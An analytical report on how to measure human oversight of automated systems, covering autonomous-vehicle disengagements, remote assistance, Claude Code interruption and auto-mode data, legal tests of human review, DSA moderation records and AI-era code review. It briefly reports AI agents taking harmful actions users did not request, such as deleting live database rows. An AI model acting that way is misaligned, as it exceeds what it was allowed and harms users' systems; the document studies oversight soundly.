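The California DMV says that disengagement reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". At face value, they show that Zoox's cars went 94 times as far between disengagements as Nuro's. Consumer Watchdog made this kind of comparison to argue that Nuro's technology wasn't ready for the road.

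Disengagement figures need to be interpreted with caution. Even with identical cars, a company will report more disengagements if it tells drivers to take over at the first doubt rather than wait, or if it tests downtown rather than on quiet suburban roads. The California DMV has also described the reporting duty in two ways. Its press release mentions technology failures and other concerns, whereas its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains its new rules, describes the old duty as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. Companies that read the duty differently would have counted different events. Publishing the figures also gave companies a reason to discourage safety drivers from taking over, which a regulator should not want.

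Small counts also make these averages imprecise. If disengagements happen independently and at a steady rate, a year with 20 of them is compatible with a true average of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. But chance can't explain Nuro's figures. Its disengagements rose from 103 to 244 while its mileage fell by a quarter, so its average dropped from 2,044 miles to 646. Worse software, harder routes or more cautious drivers could have caused the drop.

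The amount and kind of testing also varied from year to year. Companies drove 9,068,861 test miles in the year to November 2023, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). The total fell to 4,498,066 the next year, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), then doubled the year after. In the middle year, 12% of the miles had no safety driver, so dividing safety drivers' takeovers by all the miles understates how often they took over when they were present.

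The largest gap in the disengagement data is commercial service. Companies had to report disengagements only under testing permits, so a car dropped out of the data when it moved to a deployment permit, which is when the public began to depend on it. A California bill, *CA AB3061*, would have required reports for deployed cars from July 2025, but in February 2026 the California DMV still listed them as exempt. By then Waymo's whole fleet, which also operates outside California, was driving more than four million miles a week, more than Waymo's California test miles for the entire year.

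### Why the state dropped the measure

California abolished disengagement reports in new rules adopted in April 2026, which the California DMV summarises in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV said it no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful measure of a system's safety. It accepted the industry's argument that drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons, particularly in testing, and that such events needn't indicate any failure. According to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, from an earlier stage of the process, the DMV also wanted to spare companies the burden of reporting routine deactivations.

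A company that tests with a safety driver must now report system failures every month. A system failure is when the driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The company must give the time and location of each failure and choose its cause from categories such as software, hardware, weather and other road users. For cars without a driver, companies report immobilisations instead. Companies had 120 days after the rules took effect to start reporting. In its February outline, the California DMV also proposed extending both kinds of report to deployed cars, which would close the largest gap in the old series.

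The new rules are probably an improvement for a regulator that wants to know whether the cars are reliable, but a loss for anyone studying human steering. Suppose a test driver takes the wheel because she dislikes how closely the car is passing a cyclist, and engineers later find no malfunction. The old rules, as the DMV described them, counted her takeover. The new ones deliberately exclude such precautionary takeovers, which are evidence that drivers are watching and willing to act.

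The new reports also depend on somebody deciding why the driver took over. Another new measure, hard braking, avoids this problem. Companies must report when a test car's speed drops by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. This definition leaves much less room for interpretation, but it describes what the car does rather than what the driver does.

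The change is a series break, meaning that later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. If a company reported 174 disengagements one year and 30 system failures the next, nobody could tell from those numbers whether its cars had improved. To connect the series, companies would have to keep both counts for the same months, so that analysts could see how many disengagements were also system failures.

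### Remote assistance to driverless cars

When a company removes the safety driver from its self-driving cars, human help comes from remote staff. California's rules distinguish a remote driver, who can do some or all of the driving, from a remote assistant, who gives guidance while the automated system keeps control of the car.

Waymo's remote assistants don't continuously monitor any vehicle, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). The car sends a request, an assistant answers, and the driving system can use or reject the answer. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety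 incidents can move a stopped vehicle.

Most remote assistance at Waymo therefore begins when the AI stops the car or requests help. An assistant who isn't watching a car can't notice an impending mistake that its software hasn't detected. The number of requests might fall because the cars need less help, but it would also fall if the software became overconfident and stopped requesting help when it needed it.

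No autonomous vehicle company has published how often its remote staff step in. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the office wrote to in 2026 (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to disclose the figure. Markey is a critic of the industry's practices, but the refusals leave little room for interpretation. His office has announced a bill with reporting requirements.

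Staffing figures don't show how often staff receive requests. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If each request took a minute and the staff did nothing else, they could answer about 700,000 requests, or one for every 6 miles driven. If requests took up only 5% of their time, the rate would be one for every 113 miles, which is also compatible with Waymo's published numbers.

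The companies also told the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the report describes an incident in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out because it relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the incident. An intervention rate would have counted the assistant's input as one more human contribution, even though it caused the error.

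Delay could also make remote help less useful. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Tesla, whose remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, gave Markey's office no figure.

California's new rules will reveal only part of this. Reports of immobilised cars will cover cases where a human driver or a remote driver had to intervene, but they don't seem to cover advice that gets a hesitating car moving again. The DMV also proposed that companies state how many staff retrieve stranded cars, where they are and how quickly they respond, which would have described the capacity to intervene and not just its use. It withdrew the proposal after companies objected that these figures change with circumstances.

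### How people supervise a coding agent

The most detailed data on interventions concern software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The findings on interruptions come from Claude Code, where Anthropic could link a user's requests and follow whole sessions. It could not do this for the API, so there it analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message.

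Anthropic measured a turn from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the tool or given it more ambitious tasks. The figure then fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users doubled in about a month.

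A longer turn doesn't prove that people have less control, because a user may watch closely for 45 minutes and find nothing to correct, or may not be watching at all. Turn length also depends on model speed and task size. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a vendor's analysis of Claude Code data, starts a new turn only when a human provides input, and it measures supervision per session. These measures differ from Anthropic's, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be compared.

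Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Both comparisons cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

These figures compare users with different levels of experience, not one month with the next, and the overall interruption rate can fall even though experienced users interrupt more. If experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, new users interrupt 5%, and each group accounts for half of all turns, the overall rate is 7%. If an influx of new users then cuts the experienced users' share to a quarter, the rate falls to 6% without anyone changing their behaviour.

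Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. Together, these results make it more likely that Claude needed less correction, because the work should have suffered if employees had stopped paying attention. But Claude judged which tasks were hardest and whether they succeeded, and the intervention figure covers a broader set of sessions than the success rate. Neither figure measures whether employees would still have caught a serious mistake.

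Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or needed to change the requirements (5%). Most of these are redirections and ordinary takeovers. Preventing harm wasn't among the common reasons, though some corrections may have had that effect. The interruption rate therefore mainly measures everyday collaboration, and it might not visibly change even if people no longer stopped Claude for safety reasons.

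On complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic considers these stops a useful form of oversight but says Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. A measure of human steering should exclude them even if they are well timed, because a user who only answers questions depends on the AI to recognise when it needs guidance.

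### Did experienced users move from approval to monitoring?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, a fall in human approvals needn't mean a loss of steering capacity, since users now steer by interrupting instead.

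The reading is plausible, and the rise in interruptions counts against the bleakest alternative, in which experienced users approve everything and then pay no attention. But part of the rise may reflect a change in how users can object. Users who get a prompt can reject the action there, whereas users without prompts can object only by interrupting, so an objection that would have been logged as a rejection is logged as an interruption.

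A rough calculation shows how large this effect would have to be. Assume that auto-approved sessions make up 20% of turns for new users and 40% for experienced ones, and that the interruption rate depends only on whether the session has prompts. Let m be the rate with prompts and a the rate without them. Then

0.8m + 0.2a = 5% and 0.6m + 0.4a = 9%,

which gives m = 1% and a = 21%. For the absence of prompts to explain the whole rise, users without them would have to interrupt one turn in five, or 21 times as often as users with them. That seems high, so experienced users probably also interrupt more for other reasons. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would show how much more.

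Closer monitoring is only one of those possible reasons. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of the user's experience. Selection could also contribute. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the time of publication averaged about five sessions a day. These users may have been unusually engaged from the start, so the difference between 5% and 9% may partly reflect who stayed rather than what users learned. To separate these effects, Anthropic could follow the same people from their tenth session to their 750th and compare tasks of similar difficulty.

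Experienced users interrupt 1.8 times as often per turn as new users (9 versus 5), but they interrupt less often per hour if their turns last, on average, more than 1.8 times as long. Anthropic's figures for turn length combine all users, so we can't use them to compare the two groups' hourly rates.

Even a correct interpretation of interruptions would leave most turns unexplained. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users still let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. The record of those turns is the same whether the user was watching and saw nothing wrong or wasn't looking. Anthropic's later experiment with planted dangerous commands doesn't help distinguish these cases, because it tested people answering prompts rather than monitoring an agent that runs without prompts.

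The study also covers only one provider over a few months, and software developers dominate the Claude Code data. Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules prevented researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations. Code is also unusually easy to check, since a developer can run it and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that a move from approval to monitoring may be slower or look different where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it. The benefits agency is such a place, because a wrongly refused claim doesn't trigger an error the way broken code often does.

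### The August 2026 change of default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already set a different default. In auto mode, an automated classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user, and manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Business customers on the Enterprise plan or cloud platforms could still choose for themselves, although Anthropic planned to change their default too. In an October update, Anthropic announced auto mode for most of its other Claude apps.

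Anthropic justifies the change on safety grounds. The developer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was of at least production-level severity, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. These figures give no evidence that manual approval is safer, but the difference may not be entirely due to the classifier, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

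A safer product can still produce a poorer record of what people do. Suppose a user would have rejected 30 of 1,000 actions under the old default. She now sees prompts for only 20 of the 1,000, in cases where the classifier kept blocking what Claude was trying to do, and she rejects 8. Her rejection rate rises from 3% to 40%, though her judgement hasn't changed. She never sees most of the actions she would have rejected, because the classifier either blocks them or lets them through without a prompt.

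The mix of people in the record also changes. After August, most of those who still routinely answer prompts chose manual approval, work under an administrator who chose it, or belong to a group the change hadn't reached. They may be more careful than the average user or work on riskier systems, and Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A high rejection rate among them would be poor evidence of the rate among other users.

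Intervention logs now need to record machine interventions separately from human ones. At Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. If Gusto's log recorded these blocks simply as stopped actions, its intervention rate could rise while human interventions fell to zero.

Auto-approval is also no longer a useful sign of growing trust. In 2025, new users had to turn the prompts off themselves, so the rise in auto-approval from 20% to over 40% of sessions reflected their choices. New users on the affected plans now start without routine prompts and may never make that choice, which leaves interruptions as the main human action in the record.

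The change makes it possible to test Anthropic's reading of its February data. Analysts could compare the first ten sessions of people who signed up in the weeks before 14 August with those of people who signed up just after, when the models and tasks were much the same. If the absence of prompts explains the earlier pattern, the later group should interrupt far more than 5% of turns, perhaps as many as a fifth. If they also interrupt about 5%, new users will have lost the prompts without monitoring Claude any more closely.

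## What share of decisions gets meaningful human review

When a reviewer at the benefits agency spends twelve minutes on a claim and approves it, the log entry looks the same as if she had approved it unread. Both count as nominal review. Meaningful review requires someone with the authority, information, competence and time to decide differently. The share of decisions that get it can't be higher than the nominal share and may be much lower. The two shares can also move in opposite directions. If the agency orders its reviewers to sign every proposal, the nominal share rises to 100%, but the meaningful share may fall because the same people have less time for each claim.

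### What the law counts as human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions, such as explicit consent, come with safeguards. Because of the word "solely", an institution could put a clerk at the end of the process and claim that Article 22 no longer applies. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines against this, asking that human review be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data.

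The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. This test is closely related to the override rate and has the same main weakness, which is that a lender might follow a score almost every time because the score is nearly always right.

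Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which Parliament added in 2025, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, explains how to apply this. A person must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Designing or configuring the system doesn't count, because that happens long before any decision about a particular person.

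*When is a decision automated?* explains that protection under the GDPR depends on whether a decision is solely automated, whereas under the EU's AI Act it depends on whether the system is "high-risk". Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Except for some biometric identification, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to check individual outputs. It doesn't apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A benefits system would fall under the earlier date.

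| Rule | Question it poses | What it applies to | Without such review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Does the outcome draw strongly on an automated result? | Each significant decision | Unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK GDPR Article 22A | Did a person have meaningful involvement? | Each significant decision | Generally lawful with safeguards |
| AI Act Article 14 | Can people oversee the system effectively? | The high-risk system as a whole | A breach once the duty applies |

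An agency could therefore satisfy Article 14 while its staff review few individual claims, and in Britain it could legally let the AI decide most claims. None of the three rules requires an agency to publish the share of decisions that people meaningfully review.

### A rule for counting

The legal tests call for judgement case by case, whereas a time series needs a rule that a clerk can apply to every record in the same way. One workable rule counts a decision as meaningfully reviewed only if all four of these conditions hold:

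- **Authority.** The reviewer could change the result before it took effect, without a superior's permission. A written power isn't enough if managers forbid its use, as some did in Polish job centres.
- **Information.** The reviewer opened the underlying evidence, such as the payslips, and not just the AI's summary of it.
- **Competence.** Within the past year, the reviewer passed a test in deciding this type of claim without the AI.
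- **Time.** The reviewer spent at least the minimum that careful reviewers need for this type of claim, which the agency has established by timing them.

Suppose the agency's system produces 100,000 proposals and sends out 60,000 by itself. Reviewers, who have the authority to change any result, sign off the other 40,000. They open the evidence in 14,000 of these cases. Reviewers with a current test result handle 9,000 of those, and spend at least twelve minutes on 6,000 of the 9,000. The agency's nominal share is 40% and its meaningful share is 6%.

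The minimum time is the most arbitrary of the four conditions. An experienced reviewer may settle a simple claim properly in four minutes, and the twelve-minute minimum would wrongly exclude her work. It would also count a review in which someone opened the file and left the desk. Once staff know about the minimum, some will leave files open to reach it. The rule can show whether the conditions for a real review existed, but not whether the reviewer was thinking about the claim.

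### The ceiling set by time

Nobody needs to observe the reviewers to work out the most they could do. The share of decisions that can receive a proper review is at most

(reviewers × minutes each) / (decisions × minutes per review).

The agency's 20 reviewers have 180,000 minutes a month, or 1.8 minutes per decision. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, they can review at most 15,000 decisions properly, or 15% of the total. The agency would need 134 reviewers to review every decision properly.

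| Assumption | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes per review, no other work | 15% |
| Reviewers also glance at every other proposal for 30 seconds | 11.3% |
| Training, meetings and appeals take a third of their time | 10% |
| The number of decisions doubles | 7.5% |
| A review takes 30 minutes, as long as deciding from scratch | 6% |

Requiring reviewers to glance at every decision lowers the maximum share that can get meaningful review by about a quarter. Each half-minute glance is too short for a proper review, but 88,700 of them take 739 hours a month.

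If the agency announced that its staff carefully consider every case, a ceiling of 15% would show this to be false. But the ceiling can't confirm that any meaningful review takes place, because the actual share could still be zero. Tracked over time, the ceiling has one clear advantage over the override rate in that it doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy. If it falls, the institution has less human time for each decision, whatever else has changed.

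How long a proper review takes is debatable. An AI system that gathers and sorts the documents might cut the time needed from twelve minutes to six, which would double the maximum share of decisions that could be properly reviewed to 30%. That is a gain only if reviewers would still notice when the system had left out a document.

Which decisions get a proper review matters as much as how many do. The agency's AI proposes to refuse or cut a benefit in 10,000 cases a month, and the reviewers have the 120,000 minutes needed to review all of them properly. The agency could then truthfully report that it properly reviews 10% of all decisions and 100% of proposed refusals and cuts. Wrong awards would mostly go unnoticed, but the people most likely to suffer serious harm would get a real review.

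### Employers who called it decision support

The ICO examined how British employers use automated recruitment tools, many of which score each applicant for suitability or "fit". Most employers believed the tools supported their decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that, in practice, the employers were making solely automated decisions.

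The ICO often found signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of weaker candidates, and employers couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. In the ICO's case study, a hiring tool marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all of them, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicks the button to reject them.

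In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 100 are green, 300 amber and 600 red. The manager properly reviews all the greens and half the ambers, then takes 50 of them to the next stage. She has reviewed 25% of all applicants, including everyone who succeeded but only 200 (21%) of the 950 she rejected. An employer who asked only the successful candidates would conclude that every applicant had received human review. The ICO considers human involvement a working safeguard only if it covers every candidate.

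The ICO doesn't give a percentage for its own findings, so they can't be the first point in a time series. It cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely. That figure includes only people who knew they were automating. Most of the employers the ICO examined thought they weren't, so surveys of institutions about whether humans make their decisions will probably overstate human review.

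### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act, which gives users the right to appeal, also created the largest public record of automated decisions. When an online platform restricts someone's content or account, it must give its reasons and send a copy to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. On 2 September 2026, the database held 3,804,771,378 of these statements from 367 platforms, covering the previous 180 days. The platforms had labelled 43% of the decisions fully automated.

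People may not have reviewed all of the other 57%. Platforms label each decision "fully", "partially" or "not" automated. A decision could be partially automated because software flagged a post and a moderator then studied it, or because a moderator judged a single image and software then removed ten thousand copies, each with its own statement. The sample record in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide for platforms, has fields for automated detection and automated decision but none for how long a person looked or what they saw.

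Spending one minute on each of the other 57%, about 2.17 billion decisions, would take roughly 40,000 full-time moderators working the same hours as the agency's reviewers. The 367 companies could conceivably employ that many, but a minute is enough only for simple cases. The database also leaves out every decision not to restrict something, so its total doesn't cover all moderation decisions.

A few companies largely determine the headline percentage. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping filed 52.2% of them and TikTok 17.1%, and both fully automated most or all of their decisions. LinkedIn reported no automated decisions, but it filed only 0.003% of the statements, so switching to full automation would hardly have changed the headline percentage.

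Working from the Commission's monthly totals, Maynard reports in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that Google Shopping still files the large majority of statements. He warns that almost any total across platforms therefore mainly measures Google Shopping, and that nobody has audited the data. His description is hard to reconcile with the 43% figure, because a platform that filed more than half of all statements and automated all of its decisions would alone push the figure above 50%. So in the months before September 2026, Google Shopping must have either filed less than half of the statements or labelled some of its decisions as less than fully automated. Someone who saw only a falling percentage might think that human moderators were returning.

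Volumes also change quickly. The European Commission's search page, which covers the last six months, listed 3.05 billion statements in a copy from 20 July 2026, and the total grew by a quarter, to 3.8 billion, in about six weeks. Suppose one marketplace filed a billion of those statements and automates all its decisions. If it files two billion in the next half-year while all other platforms carry on as before, the fully automated share rises from 43% to 55%, although no moderator works differently. Reporting each platform's figures separately would avoid this problem.

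Researchers can compare the labels in platforms' statements about their moderation decisions with the reports that platforms publish about their own moderation, and these checks have found discrepancies from the start. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) examines 439 million statements that eight social media platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. It finds that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. It also cites earlier research which found that X claimed in its statements to moderate entirely by hand but acknowledged in its reports that it used automated tools.

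The Commission has since standardised the reports, and their content categories now match those in the database, which allows checks at scale (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the reports with 630 million statements in the database from the second half of 2025, again from eight social media platforms. They found substantial inconsistencies for all eight.

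- Facebook and Instagram labelled none of their statements fully automated, although their reports describe extensive automated moderation.
- X labelled nearly all of its statements as not automated, although it took practically every decision on the day the content appeared. The researchers call this implausible.
- Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions partially automated, but reported very high levels of solely automated moderation.
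- TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions fully automated, and its report was reasonably consistent with this.

YouTube's advertising data show the problem most clearly. The database and the report agree to within 2% on the number of actions (about 49 million and 48 million) but differ widely on the proportion that involved automation. The labels must mean different things in the two sources, because missing records can't explain the gap. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that the Commission define "solely", "partially" and "non-automated" more explicitly.

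A large change in the overall percentage may mean only that one company has reinterpreted the reporting instructions. Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, filed 237 million of the 630 million statements. If Meta reclassified half of these as fully automated, the fully automated share for the eight platforms would rise by 19 percentage points.

### Human involvement in what AI agents do

Anthropic's study of AI agents raises a similar question about what counts as involvement. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the nearly one million public API tool calls in its sample appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws.

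A human in the loop "in some way" is a much weaker condition than meaningful review. Claude classified each call from the surrounding text. Anthropic checked the results and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a person's message could mislead it when the agent's task was only to moderate that message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. It also notes that customers may review an agent's work later, outside the data Anthropic can see, so the estimates could miss some human review.

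The share also depends on whether one counts calls or agents, because counting calls gives more weight to agents that make many of them. As an extreme example, if one supervised agent makes 730 calls and 270 unsupervised agents make one call each, humans are involved in 73% of calls but supervise only one agent in 271.

The breakdown by complexity is more informative than the total. Anthropic suggests that humans are less involved in complex tasks because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because these tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant agents more independence. Both explanations are plausible, and neither implies carelessness. But people would also need the most time and skill to judge the results of complex tasks. If customers move towards such tasks, the overall share with human involvement will fall even if involvement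 at each level of complexity stays the same.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The best longitudinal evidence comes from a software company where the amount of work to review grew much faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues traditionally review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

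The company reached its target after ten months. By then, the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times the level of early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

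The share of pull requests with any human review corresponds to nominal review. Commented reviews are a rough stand-in for meaningful ones, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add, or comment only on the spelling of a variable name. About half of all pull requests received a human approval without any comment, before and after.

On these figures, the share of pull requests with a commented human review fell from 39% to 21%, but the number rose by about two thirds because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests. That is an increase of roughly a tenth per reviewer. He and colleagues report that the median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

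A falling share of reviewed decisions therefore needn't mean that people have become less able or willing to review. In this company, their capacity for careful review stayed about the same while the workload outgrew it. The number of careful reviews rose even as the share of decisions receiving one fell, so an institution needs to track both to tell whether its staff is overloaded or weakening.

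Code quality did not visibly suffer. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, didn't become a larger share of pull requests, and engineers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The measures also don't show whether the engineers still understand the product well enough to change its direction. The company had unlimited AI budgets and a strong push to use them, so the shift may be slower elsewhere.

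AI authorship alone doesn't seem to explain the decline. Among changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to receive human review than the others. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

Open-source projects show a related pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub, and counts a pull request as reviewed if someone other than the author formally reviewed it. The review rate stayed around 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI. It was typically lower for those with such traces, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for people who apparently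 run many AI agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Both studies are consistent with the idea that high volume reduces human review more than any reluctance to look at AI-written code does.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between people who think human review limits AI's productivity gains and people who want a human accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has fully adopted the first view and instructs its AI agents that humans must not review code. Its share of human-reviewed code should therefore be zero, but that would be weak evidence about whether its staff can still steer the product by other means, such as changing its specifications.

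### Hard cases for the counting rule

Suppose the agency lets the AI decide all 100,000 claims each month and has its best caseworkers spend half an hour re-checking each of 500 randomly chosen decisions. At most 0.5% of decisions then get meaningful review, and none do if the checks come after the decisions take effect. Under the ICO's test, the other 99,500 decisions are solely automated. Yet the agency may steer the process better than one whose reviewers skim everything, because a random sample would reveal a large rise in the AI's error rate. Such sampling is a form of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight.

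However, a small sample is likely to miss rare faults. If the AI wrongly refused 100 claimants a month because of an unusual type of pension, the sample would have a 61% chance of including none of them. The agency should report sampling as a separate series from the share of reviewed decisions, with the sample size and what happened to the errors. Sampling helps claimants outside the sample only if somebody uses the findings to correct their cases too.

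A reviewer who consults a second AI is harder to classify. If she reads the payslips, asks the other system whether she has missed anything and then makes up her own mind, the review meets all four conditions. If she simply approves whatever the second system approves, a mistake that both systems make will pass. The log may look the same in both cases. Research on code review suggests that the weaker form is common. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues, which found that automated agents do a substantial part of the review of AI-generated pull requests, and that the humans involved often steer the agent rather than examine the code independently.

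A second AI could also choose which proposals people review, and the share of decisions reviewed would not show how this affects the number of errors caught or the agency's reliance on AI. Suppose 5,000 of the agency's 100,000 proposals are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they properly examine. If they pick 15,000 proposals at random, those will contain about 750 errors, of which they catch about 600. If the second AI picks 15,000 that include 4,000 of the errors, the same reviewers catch 3,200. The share reviewed is 15% in both cases, but in the second case the agency relies on the second AI to tell it where to look, and its staff would rarely see the kind of error that this AI misses.

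If a reviewer reads every file with care and agrees with the AI 300 times in a row, her reviews are still meaningful, because the definition depends on whether she could have reached a different decision, not on whether she did. A court that looked only at how often she followed the AI might conclude otherwise. If she would have noticed any error, we can also infer from her record that the AI's error rate is probably below 1%, since at that rate the chance of seeing no errors in 300 claims would be only about 5%.

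An outsider can't tell from that record how carefully she reviews claims, but the agency could ask her to decide ten claims a month before she sees the AI's proposals. This would take about five of her 150 hours. If her decisions keep matching the AI's, her agreement reflects her own judgement, at least on ordinary claims. The exercise would also give her regular practice in deciding claims without the AI, which she no longer gets otherwise.

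## How long people take to correct AI-caused errors

Even careful reviewers miss some errors, and the damage depends on how quickly the institution finds and repairs them. Correction time reflects people's ability to do this, but it also includes waits for courts, budgets and software suppliers, so an institution needs to record each stage separately.

### The stages of correction

| Stage | It ends when | What mostly determines its length |
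|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone recognises that a result is wrong | Human attention and skill; automatic alerts; complaints |
| Tracing | Someone establishes that the AI caused it | Engineering, especially records of what the AI did; technical skill |
| Deciding | Someone with authority chooses a remedy | Human judgement and willingness; legal advice |
| Stopping | The process stops or changes | Engineering; contracts with suppliers |
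| Putting right | The people harmed get back what they lost | Law, money and staff time |

Suppose the benefits agency's AI starts misreading one kind of payslip on 1 March. A reviewer notices after 40 days, a technician traces the fault to the AI in another 10, and a manager decides on a remedy 4 days later. The supplier takes 21 days to install it. The agency then needs 138 days to pay everyone what they are owed, which brings the total to 213 days.

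When a similar fault appears the next year, a new law lets the agency send back payments within 31 days. Correction time falls to 146 days, which looks like a clear improvement, even though the reviewers took 80 days to notice the fault, twice as long as before.

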